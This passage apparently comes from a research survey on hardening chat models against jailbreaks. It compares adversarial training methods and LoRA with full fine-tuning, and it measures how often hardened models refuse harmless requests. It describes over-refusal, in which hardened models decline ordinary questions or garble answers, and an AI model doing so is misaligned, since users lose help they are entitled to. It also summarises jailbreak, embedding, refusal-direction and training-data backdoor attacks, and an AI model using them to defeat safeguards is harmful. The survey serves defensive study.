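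where $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on request $i$ and $B$ is the number of harmful requests in the batch. In the gradient, each request then has a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Suppose four requests have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. With $\lambda+\kappa = 20$, the hard request gets 27% of the weight, with 2 it gets 48%, and with 0.5 it gets 95%.

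The formula comes from a worst-case problem. An opponent redistributes the weights within a batch to make the loss as high as possible, but the weights may differ from equal ones by a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$. The trainer minimises the resulting loss. For one of the Zephyr models, the limit was 0.1, which lets a single request's share in a batch of eight harmful requests rise from 12.5% to about 29%. The constant $\kappa$ keeps the fraction in the exponent finite when $\lambda$ reaches zero.

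Zhang and colleagues learn $\lambda$ by gradient descent along with the adapter in one version and solve for its best value at every step in the other. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG on 40 HarmBench requests. The CAT and CAPO baselines are retrained models, and the MixAT baselines are released models.

| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | Learned $\lambda$ | Solved $\lambda$ |
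|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | – |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – |

WARDEN helped most where the base method had left the model weak, especially with CAPO on Mistral. The improvements over MixAT amount to a few replies. Those over CAT are mostly against GCG, and some are smaller than the difference between two copies of CAT. The released CAT model for Llama 3 averaged 1.3%, better than the retrained CAT model with WARDEN and a solved $\lambda$.

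Some of the gains also came with more refusals. The Llama 3 model that no attack broke answered only 65% of simple harmless requests, compared with 100% for the retrained CAT model. The drop was even larger for CAPO on Zephyr.

The evidence for adapting $\lambda$ is strongest on Mistral with CAPO. Fixing it at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting, while solving for it at every step gave 20.6%. But the learned version also starts at 5, and for CAT on the two Llama models its learning rate was 0.00001. At that rate, $\lambda$ could have moved by a few hundredths at most over a CAT run of 780 updates, so adaptive weighting can't explain the perfect score on Llama 3.

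Zhang and colleagues note that extra weight on hard training examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks. They did not test PAP, TAP or PAIR, so it's unknown whether reweighting helps models that fail against rewritten prompts.

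## Low-rank adapters compared with updating all the weights

Xhonneux and colleagues built CAT on adapters to save compute. Zou and colleagues chose them for circuit breakers because changing the weights directly was less stable and damaged ordinary behaviour more. Neither reason settles whether a model hardened through an adapter is as robust as it would be if all its weights were updated.

### What a fair test needs

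A fair test would train two copies of one chat model, one with an adapter and the other by updating all its weights. Both would use the same harmful requests, refusals, ordinary conversations, loss and attacker settings. A perturbation that breaks one copy may do nothing to the other, so the attacker has to search separately against each copy in both training and testing. The test also has to measure helpfulness, since either copy could resist more attacks by refusing more often. It needs repeated runs too, because PAIR's success rate varied widely against a single released CAT model.

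Comparing R2D2, which used full fine-tuning, with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers doesn't isolate the effect of using adapters. R2D2 also differs from them in its attack and its starting model, and either difference could explain why PAIR broke it more often than the CAT version of Zephyr. It isn't certain that LAT's jailbreak runs used adapters.

Learning rates can also decide the outcome. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* with two 400-million-parameter models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right as chat models do. The adapters had rank 16 and 8.1 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the number that full fine-tuning updates. They trained most versions with 15 random seeds and decided in advance to count adapters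 and full fine-tuning as equivalent if the confidence interval for the gap between them stayed within two percentage points either way.

At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning labelled 84.6% of prompts correctly on the encoder and the adapter 82.6%, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. The team then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. Both did best at a quarter of the conventional rate. At the conventional rate, the adapter scored 3.4 points lower on that data and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points lower. With the better rates, the adapter scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which met the team's standard for equivalence. The conventional rate may have been too high partly because these adapters multiply their update by $\alpha/\sqrt{r} = 16$, instead of the 4 given by the original LoRA formula.

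The team did not repeat the search for the decoder, where full fine-tuning led by about 2.7 points at the conventional rates. Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict closed that gap, with the adapter at 82.7% and full fine-tuning at 82.6%. These models never answer a request, and nobody attacked them during training, so we can infer little from the result about how robust a chat model would be. But it does show that one badly chosen setting can produce a gap of two or three points between adapters and full fine-tuning.

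*AnchorRep* reports a similar sensitivity in a chat model. When Mistral 7B was trained with settings that suited other models of its size, its adapter weights grew four times as large as theirs, and 30% to 100% of its replies were garbled. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter brought the weights back to normal.

### How many directions a robust refusal needs

The argument that low-rank adapters are enough is that refusal depends on only a few directions. Removing a single direction stops many chat models from refusing, and the larger structures that Wollschläger and colleagues found had at most five dimensions. An adapter that changes a few directions in each weight matrix should therefore be able to strengthen refusal.

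Full fine-tuning makes a much broader change than a low-rank adapter does. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, to refuse harmful requests. They computed the stable rank of the change to each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the change. With full fine-tuning, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. They conjecture that refusal needed only a few of these directions and that the rest interfered with reasoning.

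They support this with a linear regression model that starts with perfect weights for a base task, standing for reasoning, and then trains on a new task, standing for refusal. The two tasks depend on separate input directions. Let $C$ be the error of a model that always predicts zero, $d_{\text{new}}$ and $d_{\text{base}}$ the stable ranks of the two tasks, and $r_{\text{new}}$ the exact rank of the new one. An adapter of rank $r$ then satisfies

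$$L_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; C\Big(1-\frac{r}{d_{\text{new}}}\Big)_{+}, \qquad L_{\text{base}} \;\le\; C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{base}}} + o(1) \quad \text{if } r \ge r_{\text{new}}$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero and $o(1)$ is a term that becomes negligible when the noise is small. The first bound says that an adapter can't learn a task with far more directions than its rank. If the new task has a stable rank of 40, a rank-16 adapter is left with at least 60% of the error it would make by predicting zero. The second bound limits the damage from too much rank. With seven more directions than the new task needs, the base task loses at most about 6% of $C$ if its stable rank is 118.5, but up to 45% if its stable rank is 15.5.

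In this model, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but forgets the base task completely. The new task's data contain a little noise along the directions that the base task uses, and because the correct answers do not depend on this noise, full fine-tuning learns to ignore those directions. An adapter with just enough rank for the new task cannot also do this, and any extra rank goes towards erasing the strongest parts of the base task.

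The forgetting result assumes that training runs to convergence on the new task alone. In the theoretical model, the weights along the noisy directions shrink slowly when the noise is small, so stopping early would reduce forgetting. Most adversarial training for chat models also includes ordinary conversations, which help the model keep its abilities. The theorem therefore describes refusal training without a utility term much better than CAT or LAT.

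The opposite argument is that an attacker can exploit the low rank. An adapter adds the correction $BAx$ to a matrix's output, and this correction depends on the input $x$ only through the $r$ numbers in $Ax$. If $x$ has 4,096 numbers and the rank is 16, an attacker can move $x$ along 4,080 independent directions without changing the correction, and the frozen matrix $W_0$ responds to that movement exactly as it did before training. Full fine-tuning can change the response to every direction. But this limit applies to each matrix separately, and a perturbation that doesn't change one adapter's correction may still change another's in a later layer, so counting directions can't settle the question.

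The first of the two bounds also supports this side. Refusing a plain request may take only a few directions, while refusing under attack takes many more. The result for the DeepRefusal variant suggests the same. That variant could refuse without the refusal direction, but GCG still broke it half the time.

Full fine-tuning can also outperform low-rank adapters on tasks other than safety. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier experiments on Llama 2 7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

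### Refusal training without an attacker

The nearest evidence on chat models comes from ordinary refusal training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies, once with full fine-tuning and once with adapters of rank 8 unless stated otherwise. In a further run, they added 12,000 ordinary examples to the data for full fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and scores on MT-Bench, MMLU and the programming test HumanEval.

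| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | full, refusals only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | full, with ordinary data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | adapter, refusals only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 68.6 |
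| Llama 3.1 8B | full, refusals only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full, with ordinary data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | adapter, refusals only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B | full, refusals only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B | full, with ordinary data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.5 | 39.9 |
| Mistral 7B | adapter, refusals only | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 40.2 |

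For each model, the two "refusals only" rows are a matched comparison of full fine-tuning and adapters. Full fine-tuning gave the lower attack success rate on all three models, but it left two of them almost useless on MMLU. The adapters gave less robustness but kept nearly all the helpfulness, except on Mistral, where MMLU fell by about three points.

The fully fine-tuned models probably declined to answer MMLU questions rather than forgetting what they knew. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the models scored 9.3% and 6.3%. Mou and colleagues read the replies and found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Programming scores barely changed, which also fits this explanation. If so, full fine-tuning on refusals alone taught the models to refuse almost any question, while the adapters learned a narrower rule from the same data.

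Adding ordinary data to full fine-tuning repaired most of the damage but brought back much of the vulnerability. This run used three ordinary examples for every refusal. In separate experiments with full fine-tuning, the team varied the ratio from one to one up to five to one, and each increase in ordinary data restored some ability but reduced safety somewhat.

Adapters were not the better choice for every loss and model, even without an attacker. In preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on safety data alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen's WildJailbreak rate to 15.95%, compared with 29.40% for the adapter. Full fine-tuning kept the MT-Bench score and nearly all of the MMLU score, but the score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2% to 66.4%, a larger drop than with the adapter. On Llama and Mistral, MMLU scores collapsed after full fine-tuning with DPO, as they had with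 refusal training.

The table also has only one result for each method. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have brought full fine-tuning close to the adapter's balance of safety and helpfulness. The jailbreak prompts were fixed sets, written without reference to the trained models. Attacks optimised against each model might have shown a larger or smaller gap between the two methods.

#### The orthogonal-subspace explanation

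Mou and colleagues explain the adapters' advantage by comparing the directions that the update responds to with the directions that the original matrix responds to most strongly. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into such input directions, ordered by strength. Let the columns of $V_0$ be the strongest input directions of the original matrix $W_0$, and those of $V_\Delta$ the strongest input directions of the change $\Delta W$. The team computes

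$$\mathrm{Sim} = V_\Delta^{\top} V_0$$

and takes the largest entry as a measure of overlap. At zero, an activation made up entirely of the original matrix's main directions would pass through the update unaffected. With eight directions on each side, the largest entry was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapters changed the weights by a larger total amount in most layers, yet they moved the activations on harmless requests less and those on jailbreak prompts more.

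The low overlap could partly come from how adapters are initialized. The input directions of $BA$ are always combinations of the rows of $A$, which start as random numbers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so eight random directions would overlap very little with any eight main ones. An overlap below 0.1 is therefore not much evidence that training found directions specific to safety. The team partly addresses this by comparing the safety adapter with adapters trained on finance and programming data. Those adapters overlapped more with the original model's main directions and did more harm to its general abilities, so the training data matter too.

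The test also covers only the eight strongest directions of each original matrix. A model uses many more, so an update can avoid those eight and still disturb the others.

If the explanation is right, responding to directions the model otherwise uses little may be a weakness as well as a strength. An attacker with the weights could easily switch off such an update by suppressing those directions, without making the model less capable. Refusal-direction attacks work in a similar way.

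#### Rank 1 on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared training low-rank adapters with updating all the weights on three models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). The training data paired harmful requests with refusals. The adapters had rank 1 and covered only the feed-forward layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety on StrongREJECT's 310 harmful requests and on requests from BeaverTails, and ability on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming.

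Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. The adapters made them about as safe and left their reasoning close to the original, with small losses in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming. The researchers plotted a checkpoint after every pass through the data, five for full fine-tuning and ten for the adapters, so the comparison depends less on the choice of stopping point.

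They varied the rank on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and ability on the mathematics test and close to the best on the science test. Adapting only the "up" projection, one of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, was also enough. Adapting this matrix in only the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers (17 to 32) worked about as well as adapting it in all 48 on mathematics and science, and slightly worse on programming. Choosing earlier or later layers gave noticeably worse results. Such an adapter on 16 layers has only about 300,000 trainable parameters.

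This is the strongest evidence that refusal itself is a low-rank task, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not study jailbreaks, which they think other defences, such as input filters, should handle. A model that refuses 310 plainly worded requests may still comply when an attacker rewrites them.

The advantage also disappeared on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the only ordinary chat model they tested. Their theory would explain this if following instructions takes fewer directions than reasoning, because spare rank in the adapter does more harm to a base task with a low stable rank. However, they did not measure the stable rank of either ability, and this model is also far smaller than the other three.

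Mou and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for adapters on ordinary chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the model may matter more than whether it reasons. The two studies also differ on rank. The theory predicts that too high a rank damages the model's original abilities. Mou and colleagues found that too low a rank did slightly more damage, while too high a rank slightly weakened the safety gain.

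### Layers and rank in AnchorRep

Refusal training has an easy objective, since the model can give much the same reply to every harmful request. *AnchorRep* uses a harder one, pushing Llama 3 8B's activations away from those of a second model. Four other losses steer Llama 3 8B towards refusal and preserve its ordinary behaviour.

The table shows results for rank-32 adapters that the team trained on only some of the layers. The three success rates are for GCG suffixes optimised against Llama 3, the second model and other models. The last column is the share of 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming which the model refused.

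| Layers with adapters | Share of adapter parameters | ASR (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0–31) | 100% | 1 / 0 / 2 | 58.3 |
| 16–31 | 50% | 21 / 23 / 12 | 5.4 |
| 0–15 | 50% | 31 / 26 / 31 | 13.5 |
| 12–20 | 28% | 31 / 38 / 44 | 2.9 |
| 14–18 | 16% | 20 / 22 / 12 | 5.7 |
| 16 only | 3% | 18 / 19 / 18 | 30.2 |

The adversarial suffixes broke the original Llama 3 only 1.5% of the time when the team checked the replies by hand, and 2.5% by the automatic judge's count. The partial adapters therefore made the model much easier to jailbreak than it had been with no defence. They also made it refuse far fewer harmless requests than the original, which refused 66.1%. The training seems to have made the model less likely to refuse in general, even when a request was harmful, so these results may not show that an adapter needs to cover the whole network.

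The team restored the defence with a rank-128 adapter on layers 12 to 19. Suffix attacks succeeded against it 0.3% of the time, and it refused 5.4% of the harmless requests that sound alarming. It refused harmless requests about as rarely as the partial adapters did, but it still refused harmful ones. The rank-32 adapter on layers 12 to 20 covered nearly the same layers and failed, so the higher rank probably made the difference. Rank 32 on a few layers was too low for this loss, at least, although rank 1 was enough for plain refusal training.

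The layer results may partly reflect unstable training. In a sweep with one training run per setting, attack success rose from at most 2% to between 13% and 22% when the team moved the main loss from layer 16 to layer 15 and kept adapters on every layer. Removing half the adapters had produced a change of the same size. The final recipe was more stable, and retraining five different models on four other samples of harmful requests never gave a success rate above 5%.

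*AnchorRep* gives evidence about how much rank a demanding change to the activations can require, but not about whether full fine-tuning would have done better, because it compares adapters only with other adapters. Its training also includes no attacker. Other hardening methods use ranks from 16 to 128, but they differ in much more than rank, so comparing their results doesn't show which rank is enough.

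### Poisoned training data

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, argue that low rank makes it harder for an attacker to plant a backdoor through the training data, because an adapter responds to fewer directions and so leaves less room to hide one. But the adapter's simpler fit also makes it easier for wrong labels to mislead the whole model. They derive both claims from a theory of networks with infinitely wide layers.

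The main experiments used BERT-large, an older text classifier, trained on six language tasks with five runs per setting. When some of the training labels were flipped at random, rank-8 adapters lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the share of flipped labels. The adapters resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some tasks. These backdoors were planted by adding a short string of symbols to some training examples and changing their labels. Raising the rank made adapters more resistant to flipped labels and less resistant to backdoors.

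Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning than for low-rank adapters, which makes the effect of rank harder to interpret. The classifier comparison by Alderete and colleagues suggests that a difference in learning rate alone can shift the results.

None of these results measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are attacks on a model after training. The finding on wrong labels could still matter for hardening, because language models write much of the training data, as they did for LAT. A harmless request that ends up in the harmful set with a refusal attached is like a flipped label. If the BERT results carry over, such mistakes would affect models trained with low-rank adapters more than fully fine-tuned ones.

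## The cost in helpfulness and over-refusal

A hardened model can keep its exam scores but stop answering many ordinary questions. R2D2 is the clearest case. In the MixAT paper's tests, it scored 56.1% on MMLU, against 56.2% for Zephyr 7B, which has not been hardened. But R2D2 answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless questions, while Zephyr answered all of them.

### What the tests measure

Four tests supply most of the evidence on helpfulness, and they measure quite different things.

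- MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions on academic and professional subjects. The model only has to pick an option, so the test says little about whether it will write a useful answer.
- MT-Bench asks open-ended questions, and a stronger model grades the replies. Most papers report the grade out of 10, but *MIXAT* reports it out of 100.
- XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The usual score is the share that the model doesn't refuse, so a garbled reply can pass.
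- AlpacaEval has a judge model compare two answers to the same instruction. Fu and Wang compared each model with Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with Llama 3 70B as the judge and a correction for the length of the answers. A win rate of 50% means that the two models are equally good.

### Steady knowledge scores, missing answers

The table gives *MIXAT*'s helpfulness results for Llama 3 8B. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages, and higher is better throughout.

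| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Simple questions answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 73.3 | 100 | 98.0 |
| CAT, retrained | 58.0 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 58.3 | 67.3 | 100 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 55.9 | 72.2 | 97.5 | 84.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 60.2 | 58.6 | 100 | 84.4 |
| DualAT | 59.9 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 32.8 |
| MixAT | 59.1 | 55.6 | 85.0 | 40.0 |
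| MixAT with GCG | 58.5 | 55.2 | 92.5 | 47.6 |

No method lowered the MMLU score by more than five points, and most lowered it by less than three. After the same training, the model answered about half as many XSTest requests with CAT and fewer than half as many with MixAT. The MixAT paper claims that its method has the best trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. On Llama 3, that holds for the multiple-choice tests, but the released LAT model scored 12 points higher than MixAT on MT-Bench and 24 points higher on XSTest.

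Larger models did no better. CAT cut the XSTest score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 98.8% to 42.0%, and MixAT cut it to 47.2%. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points in both cases.

MMLU misses this partly because the team ran it without the chat format, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. The model learned to refuse inside that format. With it, R2D2's MMLU score dropped to 47.8%, against 55.6% for Zephyr, so the test does detect some of the damage when questions are formatted as user messages. But the released CAT version of Zephyr scored 55.2% in the chat format, almost the same as the original, although it answered only half of XSTest. MMLU questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model that refuses only dangerous-sounding requests can still score well.

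XSTest scores depend a lot on luck in training. MixAT reports three Zephyr training runs that used the same recipe with different random seeds. The average of three multiple-choice tests stayed between 63.8% and 64.4%, while the XSTest score was 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. The models generated their answers deterministically, so the whole spread comes from training. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two single runs therefore doesn't mean much, but the 50-point drops in the table are much larger than this spread.

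Fu and Wang measured the quality of answers to ordinary instructions and found losses just as large. These are AlpacaEval win rates in percent:

| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.86 | 36.66 | 65.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.96 | 15.76 | 29.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.70 | 67.51 | 65.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.99 | 45.71 | 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.14 | 77.07 | 74.06 |
| Gemma 2B | 63.96 | 41.75 | 40.37 |

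After 60 steps of CAT, Mistral went from beating Davinci-003 on nine instructions out of ten to losing on more than eight. The win rate doesn't separate refusals from bad answers, so it is unclear which caused the drop. Fu and Wang also placed the adapters differently from the original CAT recipe, and the original might have lowered Mistral's win rate less. Still, CAT lowered the win rate on all six models, by between 14 and 75 points.

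### Circuit breakers and the one-percent claim

Zou and colleagues claimed that circuit breakers reduce performance by less than 1%, and their averages support this. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3 8B and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral 7B. The mean of six knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama 3 and stayed the same on Mistral. Scores on single tests changed more. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, Mistral lost 2.2 points and Llama 3 lost 1.8.

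The team also tested over-refusal on 500 non-toxic English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, drawn from the WildChat collection. Llama 3 refused 11 of them (2.2%) before circuit-breaker training and 31 (6.2%) afterwards. Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6%, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. For the circuit-breaker models, the count included replies made of improbable text as well as those with refusal phrases, so it should also catch nonsense.

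The cost on everyday requests was small but not zero. WildChat is probably an easy test, though, because most everyday requests have nothing to do with harmful subjects. XSTest would be harder, but it was part of the retain set, so it isn't a held-out test for these models.

*AnchorRep* independently retrained circuit breakers and two later variants and tested them on OR-Bench Hard, a harder set of 1,320 harmless requests close to the border with harmful ones. It measured refusals and, separately, the share of garbled replies, which it calls the benign garble rate. The first two columns for each model are percentages, and MT-Bench is out of 10.

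| Defence | Llama 3: refused | Llama 3: garbled | Llama 3: MT-Bench | Mistral: refused | Mistral: garbled | Mistral: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 0 | 6.42 | 22.1 | 0 | 6.38 |
| Circuit breakers | 17.4 | 77.1 | 6.24 | 19.7 | 22.1 | 6.37 |
| RepBend | 75.2 | 0.1 | 6.23 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 6.31 |
| Triplet loss | 64.8 | 28.4 | 6.36 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 4.02 |
| AnchorRep | 58.3 | 0 | 6.53 | 26.2 | 0 | 6.33 |

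After circuit-breaker training, Llama 3 refused 17.4% of harmless requests, down from 66.0%, but answered 77.1% of them with gibberish. If no reply was counted as both a refusal and gibberish, about one request in 18 got a usable answer, compared with one in three before training. The model's MT-Bench score hardly changed.

There are good reasons not to treat 77.1% as typical of circuit breakers. The comparison comes from the inventors of a rival defence, who trained on a different dataset from Zou and colleagues and applied the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of 10 and 20. With the same changes, Mistral garbled 22.1%. But the pattern fits the method, because the rerouting loss disrupts whatever resembles a harmful answer, and answers about household poisons or lock-picking resemble harmful ones more than answers about cooking do. Lu and colleagues also found a gap of about 20 points in needless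 refusals, which is consistent with this explanation. Both results are compatible with the one-percent claim, because the tests behind it included few borderline requests.

*AnchorRep*'s own model produced no garbled replies, but the paper reports that it answers some harmful requests with fluent text that has no usable content, such as instructions for an invented device. Neither column would catch this failure. If the model does the same on borderline harmless requests, its 58.3% refusal rate on Llama 3 understates the loss of helpfulness.

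### Where over-refusal comes from, and what helps

Most of these methods train on plainly harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Requests like those in XSTest fall in between, and conversation sets such as UltraChat probably contain few of them. The training loss would then hardly depend on which of these in-between requests the model refuses, as long as it refuses the plainly harmful ones and answers the ordinary ones. That would explain why three runs of one recipe can score about the same on everything except XSTest.

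*MIXAT*'s sweep on Zephyr suggests that training on plain harmful requests contributes to over-refusal. The 19 models for which at least some batches contained such requests with perturbed embeddings had XSTest scores from 41.2% to 86.4%. Two models trained on paraphrases alone, one with perturbations and one without, scored 93.6% and 94.0%. HarmBench's plain requests are short and blunt, like the questions in XSTest, whereas the paraphrases wrap the request in a story or an argument. A model that learns to refuse everything close to a short, blunt request may well refuse similar harmless ones. Leaving out plain requests reduced robustness only modestly when the paraphrases were perturbed, as that model complied with 7.5% of plain harmful requests. Each setting was run only once, so these results need repeating.

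#### Harmless requests near the border

Circuit breakers, ReFAT and *AnchorRep* all add harmless but alarming requests to the training data to limit over-refusal. It's unclear how much this helps, because none of the three papers reports the same method with and without these examples. *AnchorRep* lowered the refusal rate on OR-Bench Hard for Llama 3 and slightly lowered it for Phi-3, but raised it by 4 to 6 points for the other three models. On FalseReject, another set of harmless requests, it raised Vicuna's refusal rate by 12.8 points.

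#### Loss weights

The balance between the loss terms matters at least as much. On Mistral, the *AnchorRep* team varied the weight on the repulsion from the second model and kept the other terms, including the pull towards refusal, fixed:

| Weight on repulsion | Change in refusals on OR-Bench Hard (points) | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +32.4 | −0.29 |
| 0.18 | +76.4 | −1.42 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | +4.1 | −0.05 |
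| 1.4 | +49.0 | −2.34 |

All four models resisted nearly every transferred attack, so attack success alone doesn't distinguish them. The team attributes over-refusal to a pull towards refusal that spreads to harmless requests unless the repulsion contains it. A repulsion weight of 0.18 did worse than no repulsion, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. The good setting looks more like a narrow window than a point on a smooth trade-off, and *AnchorRep* needs a separate search for it on every model.

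LAT is also sensitive to the choice of utility loss. In the MixAT paper, the Zephyr model trained with the KL penalty answered 93.2% of XSTest but gained almost no robustness. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning instead was harder to break but answered only 38.4%. The paper describes a steep trade-off, with each gain in robustness noticeably reducing helpfulness.

ER-CAT, which also gives the adversarial loss a much smaller weight than CAT does, raised the win rate by 28 points on Vicuna and 13 on Mistral but lowered it by 16 on Llama 3.1.

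#### Stopping earlier

Shorter training reduces the loss of general ability but not over-refusal. In the MixAT experiments, cutting CAT on Zephyr from 760 steps to 300 raised MT-Bench from 53.7 to 57.4 and returned MMLU to the original 56.2%. XSTest was 45.6% after the short run and 50.0% after the long one, a difference well within the noise. The model seems to become over-cautious early in training and lose general ability later. Fu and Wang trained for only 60 steps, and CAT still severely degraded Mistral's answers.

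### Comparing methods at equal helpfulness

A model that refuses half of all harmless requests should be harder to jailbreak, so a fair ranking compares models that are equally helpful. The *MIXAT* sweep includes enough Zephyr models to do this roughly, by grouping those with similar XSTest scores. A lower ALO-ASR is better.

| Training | XSTest answered (%) | MT-Bench | ALO-ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
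| CAT, retrained | 50.0 | 53.7 | 67.5 |
| CAT, released model | 50.8 | 55.5 | 70.0 |
| DualAT, six models | 47.2–51.2 | 49.5–54.4 | 15.0–72.5 |
| MixAT, two models | 52.4–53.6 | 50.5–53.2 | 7.5–20.0 |
| LAT with KL penalty | 93.2 | 62.1 | 97.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| MixAT, paraphrases in every batch | 93.6 | 55.8 | 12.5 |

MixAT still leads CAT by a wide margin. The order stayed the same when the two adapters were scaled up and down, and MixAT was at least as helpful as CAT at every strength. Its lead over DualAT is less certain, because the best DualAT model in the group did better than one of the two MixAT models. The LAT model kept its MT-Bench score but was hardly more robust than plain Zephyr.

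On Llama 3, whether two models count as equally helpful depends on the test. CAT and MixAT with GCG answered nearly the same share of XSTest prompts (48.4% and 47.6%), with ALO-ASRs of 82.5% and 15%, but CAT scored 10 points higher on MT-Bench. All four Llama 3 models trained on paraphrases scored below 60 on MT-Bench, while CAT and both LAT models scored above 65, so training on paraphrases may have hurt conversational ability in a way XSTest doesn't measure.

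It is unclear whether MixAT or the released LAT model has the better trade-off between robustness and helpfulness on Llama 3. Attacks broke MixAT on only six fewer requests out of 40 than LAT, and LAT was clearly more helpful on both XSTest and MT-Bench. To settle the question, someone would have to train LAT harder, or MixAT more gently, until the two were equally robust or equally helpful.

On three models, Fu and Wang's methods had win rates within about three points of each other, so their robustness can be compared at similar helpfulness. Averaged over the six attacks, attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT than against CAT on Llama 2 (5.7% against 12.4%) and Qwen2.5 (9.0% against 12.5%), and about equally often on Gemma. On Vicuna, the methods can instead be compared at similar robustness. With the regulariser's coefficient at 0.4, GCG and BEAST each succeeded about 12% of the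 time against ER-CAT, slightly less than against CAT, and ER-CAT's win rate was 57.2%, compared with 36.7% for CAT. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT had a lower win rate than CAT and a slightly higher average attack success rate.

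## Later attacks that use the model's weights

Zou and colleagues tested their circuit-breaker models against an attack that could change the input embeddings by any amount. They reported that it succeeded on 9.6% of requests for Llama 3 8B and 15.7% for Mistral 7B. In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler modified the embedding attack and raised its success rate on the same models by more than 80%. This almost certainly means percentage points, which would put the new rate at around 90% or above. Simko and colleagues later ran an embedding attack on the Llama 3 model and got a similar rate with HarmBench's judge.

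The original success rates of under 10% should have looked odd, because the attacker had complete freedom over the input. The most likely explanation for such a low rate is a fault in the attack. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool an image classifier by replacing the image. Text models don't necessarily behave the same way, but when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the radius limit from their embedding attack, it broke every CAT model they had trained.

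The amount of harmful content these attacks appear to obtain depends on the judge. With the StrongREJECT judge, Simko and colleagues' rate was less than a third as high, though still about three times the original figure.

### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

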